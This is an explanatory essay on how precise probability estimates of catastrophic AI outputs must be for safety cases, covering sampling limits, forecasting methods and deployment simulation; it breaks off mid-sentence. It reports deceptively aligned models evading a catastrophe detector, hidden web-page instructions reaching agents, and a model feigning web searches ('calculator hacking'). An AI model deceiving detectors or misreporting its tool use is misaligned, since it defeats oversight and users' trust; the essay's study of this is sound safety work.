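# What accuracy do risk estimates for deployed AI systems need?

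## What is being estimated, and what could "accurate" mean?

Risk estimation for AI systems means estimating the probability that a system will do serious harm once people are using it. For everyday faults, such as a wrong date or a clumsy translation, a developer can run the system many times and count the errors. Catastrophic faults should be far too rare to count this way, but people send language models billions of queries a day, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. At that volume, a fault that occurs once in a billion queries turns up daily.

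A developer who wants to show that such a model is safe enough to release may therefore need to estimate a very small probability. With numbers this small, the size of the error depends heavily on how one measures it. If the true probability is 10^-15 and the estimate is 10^-9, the estimate is off by less than a billionth but is a million times too high.

### The probability of a catastrophic response

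A model, a source of inputs and a rule for what counts as a catastrophe together define the quantity being estimated. The Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep AI systems within their designers' intentions, introduces all three in its theoretical essay *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, using the example of an imaginary engineering assistant. An engineer submits a project description x, and the model M responds with a suggested action M(x). The developer wants the assistant never to suggest anything that would cause large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device. The essay reserves "catastrophic" for behaviour that must never occur in the real world, such as destroying all life on Earth. A self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is bad but doesn't meet this definition.

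To apply the rule, the developer needs a catastrophe detector C, a procedure that labels an output 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. The Alignment Research Center assumes that C has a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophe, and that a useful assistant can exist without ever triggering it. It also assumes that running C is practical during training but not on every output after release, since a developer who could check every output might simply block the bad ones. In practice the detector may be another AI model. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives the example of checking whether a model has written buggy code by asking GPT-4 whether the code contains a bug, and counting the event as having occurred if the reply ends in yes. Angell and colleagues use a judge model that scores responses to harmful requests from 0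 to 1, and count scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. A different cut-off would give a different probability for the same model and requests.

The last thing to specify is the input distribution D, which states how likely each input is. Wu and Hilton use artificial distributions, including one that draws every token (a word or fragment of a word) at random from a list of hexadecimal strings. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, a 2026 paper on severe responses, also starts by defining an explicit reference distribution over prompts. A developer preparing a release would want a distribution closer to what users will type. D can also describe an attacker. The Alignment Research Center treats a red team, a group that deliberately searches for failures, as a process that produces inputs with certain probabilities. One can then ask how likely the team is to produce a catastrophic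 input, even if it has never produced one.

With these in place, the per-query catastrophe probability p is the chance that one query, drawn from D, leads to behaviour that C labels catastrophic:

p = Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D.

Wu and Hilton study models that always output the highest-scoring token, so the only randomness is in the inputs. Most chatbots also choose their words partly at random. Angell and colleagues gave several small open models 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get round the safety training. Llama-3.1-8B produced a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, always choosing the most likely next token, and produced at least one harmful response to 74.0% of them when it randomly sampled 10,000 responses to each. For a deployed system, p therefore has to be an average over both the queries and the responses sampled for each query.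 Innocent rewordings of a request also changed the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so the probability for one query is a poor estimate of p.

Once M, D and C are fixed, p is a definite number, even if nobody can find it. Testing on sampled queries, the obvious way to estimate p, fails when p is far below 1/n, where n is the number of queries, because the observed rate is then almost always zero. As Wu and Hilton point out, a tester who observes zero cannot tell whether p is 10^-10 or 10^-20. Calculating p from the network's inner workings is difficult for other reasons.

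### Where the number enters a safety case

Such a number usually appears in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. They have since spread to sectors such as cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. AI developers have adopted them more recently and less completely. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, treats safety cases as an aspiration and says it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

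*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. An estimate of p is evidence, and the largest acceptable chance of catastrophe is part of the objectives. The scope must state the input distribution and the expected amount of use, because a change in either can invalidate the argument. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) use a definition that requires the estimated probability that the AI systems cause a catastrophe during a deployment window to be below an acceptable threshold. They give 0.1% as an example and recommend lower thresholds for worse outcomes.

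Many safety cases contain no such figure. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists risk-based arguments as one of five types, which also include arguments that compare one system with another. Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases concentrate on release, whereas safety engineers expect the argument to run from early design to decommissioning. An accurate value of p would settle one premise of the argument but would not meet that objection.

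The threshold that Clymer and colleagues describe applies to a whole deployment, while p applies to one query. Three more quantities connect the two. The deployment volume N is the number of queries the system answers over the period considered. The risk budget δ is the largest chance of at least one catastrophe in that period that the decision-maker will accept. The per-query threshold τ is the largest p that fits the budget. It is about δ divided by N, because the chance of at least one catastrophe in N queries is at most N times p.

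Take a system that answers N = 10^12 queries a year, or roughly 2.7 billion a day, and a decision-maker who will accept a δ of 1%. Then

τ ≈ 0.01 / 10^12 = 10^-14 per query.

The 1% is for easy arithmetic and is not a recommendation. If the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues mention were applied to the same year of use, τ would be 10^-15.

### Five ways to be accurate

The Alignment Research Center compares ways to estimate a hard-to-compute probability and remarks that choosing among them requires knowing what kind of accuracy one wants, and that this depends on what the estimate is for. The estimate, written p̂, could be accurate in at least five senses.

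Additive error is the kind familiar from opinion polls, where a result is good to within three points either way. The guarantee is

|p̂ − p| ≤ ε,

with the same ε whatever the size of p. For rare events it can be very easy to satisfy. Whenever p is no larger than ε, a procedure that ignores the model and always reports zero meets it.

Multiplicative error scales with the probability itself. For some factor k greater than 1,

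p/k ≤ p̂ ≤ kp.

If p̂ is within a factor of k of p, a decision-maker knows that p lies between p̂/k and kp̂. An estimate of zero no longer counts as accurate when p is positive, since zero is not within any factor of a positive number. This failure occurs in practice with importance sampling, a common technique that draws from a distribution in which the rare event is common and then reweights the results to recover its true probability. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that versions of importance sampling that search among possible inputs often find none that trigger the rarest events, and so return an estimate of exactly zero.

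Log-scale error counts the distance in orders of magnitude, or powers of ten:

|log10 p̂ − log10 p| ≤ d.

This is equivalent to the multiplicative guarantee. Undoing the logarithm gives p/10^d ≤ p̂ ≤ 10^d × p, so a worst-case error of d orders of magnitude is the same as a factor of k = 10^d. An estimate within one order of magnitude of p is within a factor of 10, and one within a factor of 2 is within about 0.3 orders of magnitude.

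The two descriptions give different results only when someone averages the errors. Suppose one estimate is ten times too high and another ten times too low. In orders of magnitude, the errors are +1 and −1, which average to zero. The ratios of estimate to truth are 10 and 0.1, which average to 5.05. Ignoring the signs prevents the cancellation, but there is a more serious problem, which is that an average can hide a very large error. If nine estimates out of ten are perfect and the tenth is too low by ten orders of magnitude, the average error is one order of magnitude, but a bound that covers all ten must allow for a factor of 10^10. Much of the research reports averages of this sort. Angell and colleagues plot an average log-ratio between their estimates and those from brute-force sampling, and Wu and Hilton include squared error on the log scale among their results. These averages help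 compare methods, but a safety case usually relies on a single estimate, and an average doesn't limit the error in that estimate.

A one-sided upper bound drops the demand for closeness. It is a number U with

p ≤ U,

either with certainty, as when someone has proved it, or with a stated confidence. A 95% confidence bound comes from a procedure that produces too low a number in at most 5% of its uses. How far p lies below U remains open.

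The last candidate requires only a judgment of whether p is above or below a threshold τ, not an estimate of p. No procedure with any error can reliably distinguish a p just above τ from one just below it, so the definition allows a gap. A threshold test with a gap must answer "above" when p > τ and "below" when p < τ/k, and may give either answer in between. A test this coarse might be enough for one use the Alignment Research Center has in mind, which is detecting deceptively aligned systems. These systems have harmful aims and pretend to be harmless during training. The Center argues that catastrophic actions are complicated, so a benign system will hardly ever take one by accident, while a deceptive system will sometimes choose one and will therefore have a much higher p. If that is right, a test with a wide gap could tell the two apart. The result depends heavily on the detector C, because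 a deceptive system that knows which catastrophes C will miss can keep its measured p low.

Some of these guarantees imply others. An estimate p̂ that is within a factor of k of p gives an upper bound, kp̂, and a threshold test that answers "below" whenever kp̂ ≤ τ. That test never passes a system whose p exceeds τ, and it always passes one whose p is below τ/k², so its gap is k² rather than k. Conversely, a threshold test with gap k can give an estimate if it is run at a series of thresholds, each k times lower than the last. p is within a factor of k of the first threshold at which the answer switches from "below" to "above". An upper bound U is not enough for a threshold test, because rejecting every system with U > τ keeps out the dangerous ones but may also keep out any number of safe ones.

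### Valid guarantees and useful ones

A guarantee can be valid, meaning that it holds, without being useful for making a decision. For example, the statement that a probability p ≤ 1 holds for every system, so it doesn't help anyone decide. A valid upper bound that is too high to support any decision is called vacuous.

Validity is hard to check for probabilities this small. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* found close agreement between its estimates and direct sampling wherever it tried both, and it claims accuracy only in that range, although its method can produce much smaller estimates. Suppose, though, that every guarantee holds and that the true p is 10^-16, which the decision-maker does not know. The chance of a catastrophe in the year is then about 10^12 × 10^-16 = 10^-4, or 0.01%, which is a hundredth of the budget, so a decision-maker who knew p would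 deploy.

| What the decision-maker receives | What follows about p | Chance of catastrophe in the year | Within the 1% budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An estimate of 0, with additive error of at most 10^-6 | Between 0 and 10^-6 | Anything from zero to near certainty | Cannot tell |
| An estimate of 10^-16, good to a factor of 10 | Between 10^-17 and 10^-15 | 0.001% to 0.1% | Yes |
| An upper bound of 10^-15 | At most 10^-15 | At most 0.1% | Yes |
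| An upper bound of 10^-12 | At most 10^-12 | No useful limit, since N × U = 1 | Cannot tell |

An error of one in a million is small for most purposes, but it is a hundred million times larger than τ, so the additive estimate leaves the decision-maker knowing almost nothing. The problem is the size of ε. With ε = 10^-15, an estimate of zero would give p ≤ 10^-15, the same bound as the third row.

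The second row involves some luck. An estimate good to a factor of 10 could have come out anywhere from 10^-17 to 10^-15. At 10^-15, the decision-maker could have concluded only that p was at most 10^-14, which is exactly τ, so the system would still pass. If the true p were 10^-15, still only a tenth of τ, the estimate might come out at 10^-14. The decision-maker would then have to allow for a p of 10^-13 and could not approve the system on that evidence.

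The system would also pass a threshold test with k = 10, because 10^-16 is below τ/k = 10^-15. If p were between 10^-15 and 10^-14, the system could either pass or fail.

The bound of 10^-12 is as valid as the bound of 10^-15, but it is vacuous over a year of 10^12 queries. With the same 1% budget, a service that answered 10^10 queries a year would have a per-query threshold of 10^-12, so the bound would be just low enough.

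## How does a tiny risk per query become a risk for a whole deployment?

### From one query to a year of use

A single query passes without catastrophe with probability 1 − p. If the N queries in a year are independent of one another, they all pass with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

When p is very small, the chance of at least one catastrophe is almost exactly 1 − e^(−Np), so it depends only on the product Np. This product is the expected number of catastrophes, or the average over many imagined repetitions of the year. When Np is well below 1, the chance is very close to Np. For example, if N = 10^12 and p = 10^-14, Np is 0.01 and the chance is 0.00995.

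Multiplying the number of queries, N, by the chance of harm per query, p, no longer gives a good estimate of the chance of at least one harmful output as Np approaches 1. Angell and colleagues consider a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, and give the daily chance of a harmful output as approximately 1. The model produces an average of one harmful output a day, but some days have two or more and others have none, so the chance of at least one on a given day is 63%.

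Independence is a strong assumption, and the upper limit on the risk does not need it. Imagine counting the catastrophes in each repetition of the year. The count is at least 1 in every year that has a catastrophe and 0 in every other year, so the average count cannot be smaller than the fraction of years with a catastrophe. The average count is Np however the failures are related, because averages add up even when the events influence one another. Therefore

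Pr[at least one catastrophe] ≤ Np.

Mathematicians call this the union bound. It makes a per-query threshold of δ/N safe whatever the connections between queries.

Real traffic is close to the 10^12 queries a year in the example. OpenAI (2025) counted more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day in July 2025, or about 9 × 10^11 a year. The next month, Samaa TV reported that the company put the number at more than three billion a day, with weekly users about to reach 700 million. By July 2026, according to OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence*, the company's models had more than a billion active users. If each of them sends as many messages as users did in August 2025, the total is about 4.3 billion a day, or 1.6 × 10^12 a year. At that volume, a 1% budget allows a p of about 6 × 10^-15, and a model with a p of 10^-14 would exceed it, with a yearly risk of about 1.6%. The traffic estimate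 is rough and may be too low, since OpenAI finds that people send about 50% more messages a day six months after signing up.

Risk can also be measured per model call instead of per message. An agent, meaning a model that works through a task in many steps, may call the model many times after one request. Either unit works as long as p and N use the same one. Multiplying a risk per model call by the number of messages would give too low a total.

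### How errors grow with use

Over N queries, an additive error of ε in p becomes an error of Nε in the expected number of catastrophes. Suppose a developer knows p to within 10^-9. For a pilot of 10,000 queries, the expected number could be off by at most 0.00001, which is small enough. For a year of 10^12 queries, it could be off by 1,000. Keeping that error to a tenth of the 1% budget would require an ε of 10^-15, and every tenfold increase in use would require an ε ten times smaller.

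A multiplicative error does not grow in this way. If p̂ is within a factor of k of p, then Np̂ is within a factor of k of Np, for both the pilot and the year. The same bound also holds for sums. A developer might estimate the risk separately for coding, medical questions and casual chat. If each estimate is within a factor of k of the true value, so is their sum, weighted by the number of queries of each type.

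The chance of at least one catastrophe cannot exceed 1, so it stops rising in proportion to the risk per query, p, once Np gets close to 1, where N is the number of queries. The following figures assume that queries are independent.

| True expected number (Np) | True chance of at least one | Chance if p̂ is ten times too low | Chance if p̂ is ten times too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 1.0% |
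| 0.1 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1 | 63% | 9.5% | More than 99.99% |
| 10 | More than 99.99% | 63% | Practically 100% |

When Np is 1, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 63%, so overestimating p tenfold makes the estimated chance only 1.6 times too high. This is little help to someone deciding whether to release a model, since a 63% chance is already far above any reasonable limit. The estimated number of events is still ten times too high, which matters for harms that can happen repeatedly.

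### Unequal and connected risks

So far we have assumed that every query carries the same risk, but a few queries may carry nearly all of it. Consider two models with a p of 10^-14. The first has that risk on every query, while the second has no risk except on one query in ten billion, where it fails with probability 10^-4. In a year of 10^12 queries, the second model receives about 100 dangerous queries, so its expected number of catastrophes is 100 × 10^-4 = 0.01, the same as for the first. If the queries arrive independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the year is also the same.

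For a fixed list of N queries with risks p₁ to p_N and independent responses, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N). This is at least 1 − (1 − p̄)^N, where p̄ is the average risk, and at most the sum of the risks. The two bounds are nearly equal when the sum is well below 1.

The models differ in how easily a tester can find the problem. A test set of a million queries has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including even one query that is dangerous for the second model.

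Failures can also be correlated. Copies of a model share the same weights, so an input that makes one fail is likely to make others fail too. Such an input might be a prompt that spreads on social media, or a web page with hidden instructions that thousands of agents read. Each query taken alone still has probability p of leading to catastrophe, and the expected number of catastrophes is still Np, but they come in bursts.

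Suppose that p is 10^-12, a hundred times the threshold τ, so that Np = 1. With independent failures, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the year is 63%. If failures only ever come in bursts of 1,000, there must be about one burst per thousand years to produce the same average. The chance of any catastrophe in a given year is then about 0.1%, well within the budget. In general,

Pr[at least one catastrophe] = Np / (average number of catastrophes in a year that has any).

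The union bound is still valid in this case, but it is a thousand times too high. A decision-maker could use the lower figure only with evidence that failures cluster, which testing queries one at a time does not provide. The lower figure can also mislead, because a year with 1,000 catastrophes counts the same against the budget δ as a year with one. Np is still the relevant number for someone concerned with total harm. Uncertainty about p has a similar effect to a shared trigger, because all the queries share the same unknown p.

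### Forecasting the worst queries

When a few rare queries carry most of the risk, a small test will usually miss them, but it may contain queries that come part of the way to failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these near misses to forecast behavior over many more queries.

The method starts from a query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a response sampled for that query shows the unwanted behaviour. A single response shows only whether the behaviour occurred that time, while the elicitation probability can distinguish a refused request that had a one-in-a-thousand chance of success from one that had a one-in-a-billion chance.

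They use these probabilities to forecast three quantities. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries of a deployment. The behaviour frequency is the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a cut-off, such as 0.5. The aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of the n queries produces the behaviour when the model answers each query once. Of the three, the aggregate risk is closest to what a risk budget limits. It uses the product formula for unequal risks, which assumes that responses are independent.

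To extrapolate, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability q to a score

ψ = −log(−log q),

which rises with q and spreads out both the tiny probabilities and those close to 1. They then rely on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three patterns. In the Gumbel pattern, the logarithm of the fraction of queries scoring above ψ is close to a straight line for high scores:

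log(fraction above ψ) ≈ aψ + b, with a negative.

They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set and extend it. The score that one query in n exceeds is then −(log n + b)/a, which they convert back into a probability.

Each tenfold increase in queries therefore divides −log q by the same number. Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^-8, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^-4. The exponent has halved, so the line predicts 10^-2 for one query in 10,000 and 10^-1 for one in 100,000, even though none of the first thousand queries looks alarming. Extended to one query in 10^12, the same line gives 98%. The line always rises, so if extended far enough, it predicts that some query will make the model fail almost every time. If a model's elicitation probabilities have a ceiling below 1, a long enough forecast will be too high.

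The choice of the Gumbel pattern rests partly on an analogy. Researchers have found that a language model's average error falls predictably with more training, and Jones and colleagues suggest that searching through more queries resembles more training. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but the evidence for the method comes from the experiments.

In the main experiments, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. In most tests, the unwanted behaviour was producing one specific sentence containing harmful information, because a single pass through the model gives the exact probability of a fixed sentence. The comparison method, log-normal, fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest.

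| Forecast, misuse experiments | Average error, Gumbel method (orders of magnitude) | Average error, log-normal method (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, from 100 to 1,000 queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, from 100 to 1,000 queries | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Worst-query forecasts for deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The share was 86% when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000. The Gumbel method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases and the log-normal method in 72%. This difference is important because an underestimate makes a model look safer than it is.

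An average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude in the aggregate risk is a factor of about 20. To allow for an error of that size with a budget of 1%, a decision-maker would need a forecast of 0.05% or less. Even that would not cover the errors that are larger than average.

Jones and colleagues also tested less artificial behaviours. They sampled 100 to 500 responses per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether each contained a key term. The error for the worst query averaged 0.17 orders of magnitude, but so few samples can only measure fairly large probabilities, where there is less room for error. They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different system prompts, the instructions a developer uses to set up an assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The error for the worst system prompt averaged 0.06 orders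 of magnitude on individual questions. The error for the fraction of system prompts that led to a misaligned choice averaged about 1 order of magnitude.

The deployments were at most about three orders of magnitude larger than the evaluation sets. Errors grew slowly within that range. For aggregate risk, the average error rose from 1.14 orders of magnitude at 10,000 queries to 1.36 at 500,000. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but they did not test this because generating the data would be too expensive. Forecasting risk for 10^12 queries from 1,000 would mean extrapolating over nine orders of magnitude, and a developer would have to score a billion queries to stay within three. The forecasts also lack uncertainty estimates and assume that evaluation queries come from the same distribution as deployment queries.

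### Why a forecast can be too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, work out where the errors in this method come from. They compare the forecast with the highest score that actually occurs in deployment and split the difference into parts:

forecast − highest actual score = rank term + curvature term − occupancy term + a remainder.

The rank term is noise from which queries happen to be in the evaluation set. Its distribution is the same for every model except for its scale, which depends on how spread out the highest scores are. When the forecast comes from a line fitted through ten points, this noise tends to make it too high, which may help explain why Jones and colleagues saw more overestimates than underestimates.

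The curvature term appears when the highest scores do not follow a straight line. The forecast is too low if they climb faster than the line and too high if they level off.

The occupancy term appears when deployment contains a rare kind of query that the evaluation set lacks, and it always lowers the forecast. In Schwarzer and Niekum's example, one prompt in a hundred million makes a chatbot likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A million test prompts would probably include none of these, while ten billion real ones would include about a hundred. If the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts reveals little about its behaviour on the rare ones, no forecasting method that uses only ordinary prompts can correct the forecast.

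The remainder becomes negligible in large evaluation sets only for some kinds of tail. If the scores have a heavy tail or a firm upper limit, the remainder can be as large as the rank term.

To test the method on real queries, Schwarzer and Niekum took 85,601 prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of conversations between users and chatbots. They scored each prompt by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and repeated each forecast 200 times, each time from a random set of 44 prompts. For every model, the typical forecast of the worst prompt's probability was too low at some deployment size. At the deployment size where each model's forecasts fell furthest short, the median shortfall ranged from a factor of 5 to a factor of 246, with no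 clear trend by model size.

These factors are the worst result for each model, and they come from very small evaluation sets and a behaviour much milder than a catastrophe. A separate analysis of a similar offensive-word score on one small model made forecasts for deployments ten times larger than the evaluation set. The average forecast was too low with 1,000 evaluation prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and clearly too high with 25,000. A developer therefore cannot correct every forecast by adding the same margin.

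### Making the model easier to forecast

Since the curvature and occupancy terms depend on the model, Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the simple forecast works. During extra training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small evaluation set and a large pretend deployment. They use the small set to forecast the highest scores in the deployment, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's squared error.

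A model could satisfy this objective by becoming more dangerous in a predictable way. In one run without safeguards, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version of the method therefore uses only the adjustments that would lower a score.

The main language-model test is a game in which a small Qwen3 model must keep a password secret. Each evaluation set has 44 prompts, and each deployment has 891, including a few highly effective attacks that the evaluation set usually lacks. The training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Training the model only to leak less reduced it by a factor of less than 6, although both methods lowered the worst leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude. In a second test, where an agent crosses a grid with rare traps, the training reduced the error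 by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training to perform better.

The results on real prompts were weaker. After the first attempts on the toxic WildChat prompts, the models answered even ordinary questions mostly with asterisks, and Schwarzer and Niekum do not count those runs as evidence. A version designed to change the model as little as possible reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast on 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. The models still answered ordinary questions normally.

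Training against a risk score can also make the score less trustworthy. The password score depends only on the first token of the reply, so a model could learn to leak the password later in the reply instead. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in 8,064 longer replies from each of the original and trained versions of a 4-billion-parameter model. The original leaked the password in 388 replies and the trained version in none.

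The method needs risk scores for a set of training inputs as large as the deployment it simulates. In the password, trap and gentler WildChat experiments, the simulated deployments had between 891 and 2,050 inputs. Schwarzer and Niekum expect the training to be most useful when a developer needs many forecasts from small evaluation sets, which would justify the work of scoring the large sets. To make a single forecast about 10^12 queries, the developer would have to either score a training set of that size or rely on the line well beyond the range of the training.

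## How small a probability can testing measure?

### Sampling error

The simplest way to estimate p is to draw n queries at random from the input distribution, run the model on each one and divide the number of catastrophic responses by n. The result will differ from p by chance. The typical size of the difference is the standard error:

√(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error is at most 1/(2√n) for any p. With 10,000 queries, it is at most half a percentage point, so the estimate falls within one percentage point of p about 95% of the time. This guarantee is additive, meaning that it limits the absolute error, not the error relative to p. Because the error shrinks with the square root of n, each extra decimal place of accuracy takes a hundred times as many queries.

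When the failure probability p is small, the standard error of an estimate from n queries is close to √(p/n), and reducing it to ε takes about p/ε² queries. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that fails once in 100,000 runs. Measuring that rate with a standard error of one in a million, or a tenth of the rate, takes ten million runs. If p is 10^-14, the same relative precision takes 10^16 queries. A service that receives 10^12 queries a year would take 10,000 years to reach that number.

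A decision-maker who only wants to know whether p is below the threshold τ needs less precision. Suppose the additive error is at most τ/4, and the decision-maker approves a system whenever the estimate is at most 3τ/4. The decision-maker then approves no system with p above τ and every system with p below τ/2. This is a threshold test with a gap of 2. An additive guarantee is therefore enough for a yes-or-no decision if the error is small compared with τ. But for τ = 10^-14, the error must be at most 2.5 × 10^-15. If p is close to τ, achieving this with 95% confidence takes about 6 × 10^15 queries, or 6,000 years of traffic.

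### What a clean test record proves

If catastrophes are as rare as the developer hopes, a test of any practical size will find none. The tester can still calculate an upper bound. The 95% upper bound U is the value of p at which the chance of a clean test, (1 − p)^n, falls to 5%:

(1 − U)^n = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The exact expression is called the binomial bound, and the approximation is the rule of three. For 30 trials without a failure, the exact bound is 9.5% and the rule gives 10%. The difference shrinks as n grows. For 99% confidence, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.6. Drug-safety specialists use the rule to put an upper bound on the risk of a side effect that nobody in a clinical trial experienced. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

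| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on p | Time to receive this many queries at 10^12 a year | Upper bound on expected catastrophes in a year (N × U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3 × 10^-6 | About 30 seconds | 3 million |
| 1 billion | 3 × 10^-9 | About 9 hours | 3,000 |
| 10^12 | 3 × 10^-12 | 1 year | 3 |
| 3 × 10^14 | 10^-14 | 300 years | 0.01 |

A full year of use without a catastrophe gives no useful upper bound on the risk for the following year. Showing that the probability of catastrophe is below 10^-14 per query takes 3 × 10^14 trials without one. Since a test query takes about as much computation as a real one, the developer would have to use as much computation before launch as 300 years of service, and run the catastrophe detector on every response.

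A safe system could still fail such a test. If p were 10^-15, a tenth of the threshold, 3 × 10^14 trials would have a 26% chance of producing at least one catastrophe. One catastrophe raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the tester would need roughly 1.7 × 10^14 more trials without a catastrophe to bring the bound back down to 10^-14.

The bound also depends on the detector, because a catastrophic response that the detector misses counts as a clean trial. Medical reviewers face the same problem, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly investigators looked for side effects before relying on a count of zero.

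### The same limit in aircraft software

Engineers faced this problem decades ago, when computers began to control aircraft. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight-control program whose chance of failing during a ten-hour flight must be at most 10^-9. The program processes ten inputs a second, or 360,000 in a flight, so its failure probability per input must be at most 2.78 × 10^-15. This is about a quarter of the 10^-14 threshold for the language model.

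If the program only just meets the requirement, a single copy would run for an average of 10^10 hours, or 1,141,550 years, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years. A developer can run many more copies of a language model than that, but the first failure would still take an average of about 3.6 × 10^14 inputs across all copies.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a period without failures. They use Bayesian statistics, which combines an observer's earlier beliefs with new evidence. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a system with a clean record of length t₀ survives for a further time t is

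t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After a thousand clean hours, the system has an even chance of lasting another thousand. Likewise, after a clean first year, the language model would have an even chance of a clean second year. This observer would need to have seen 99 clean years to be 99% sure that the next one will be clean, and so keep within a 1% risk budget.

An observer with good reasons for confidence could start from a stronger belief, but nearly all of the final confidence would then have to come from that belief rather than from testing. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of someone who needs a median time to failure of a million hours and can test for only a thousand. To reach the required confidence, that person must essentially believe before the test that the system will meet the requirement. A developer's good record provides only modest support for such a belief. If all eight of a developer's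 earlier systems met the requirement, an observer who began with no opinion should give the ninth a 9 in 10 chance of meeting it.

Both papers also examine ways of avoiding such long tests. One is to fix each fault as testers find it and extrapolate the improvement. In one program that Butler and Finelli discuss, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the flight-control requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. The most frequent faults tend to appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it helps less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except another long run without failures. Retraining a language model after a failure raises the same problem, because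 it can change how the model responds to queries it used to handle safely.

Developers can also combine several safeguards and multiply their failure probabilities. If a model produces a catastrophic response once in 10^7 queries, and a separate filter misses one catastrophic response in 10^7, the two together would let one through in 10^14 queries. Supporting each figure would take only about 3 × 10^7 trials without a failure. The multiplication is valid only if the filter is no worse at catching the model's actual catastrophic responses than the ones it was tested on. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini suggest this happens partly because some inputs are difficult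 for every version. Checking that two safeguards fail together only once in 10^14 queries would take about as many trials as checking a single system for that failure rate.

### Rehearsing a release with real conversations

Random sampling is practical for faults that are much more common, and OpenAI has tested how well it predicts a model's behaviour in real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The model awaiting release writes the next reply. AI graders check each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of tools or producing disallowed sexual content. The share of replies showing each kind is the predicted rate, which is compared with the rate the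 same graders find in real use after release.

The study covers four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. It includes only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It leaves out business accounts, conversations with attached files and traffic from software that connects to the models directly, so it covers only part of OpenAI's real traffic.

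OpenAI's June 2026 post *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* gives the project's median error as a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the predicted rate. Assuming that the rate would stay at the previous model's 11.0 would have been wrong by a factor of only about 3.

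A larger sample would not have prevented this error. Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own release, so that the simulation used the same kind of conversation as the real deployment. Most of the large errors remained, so they came from differences between the simulation's software and the live service. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The standard error and the rule of three account only for chance in the sample, so a developer could not have used either to detect the factor-of-21 error.

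The researchers tested three hypotheses on GPT-5.4:

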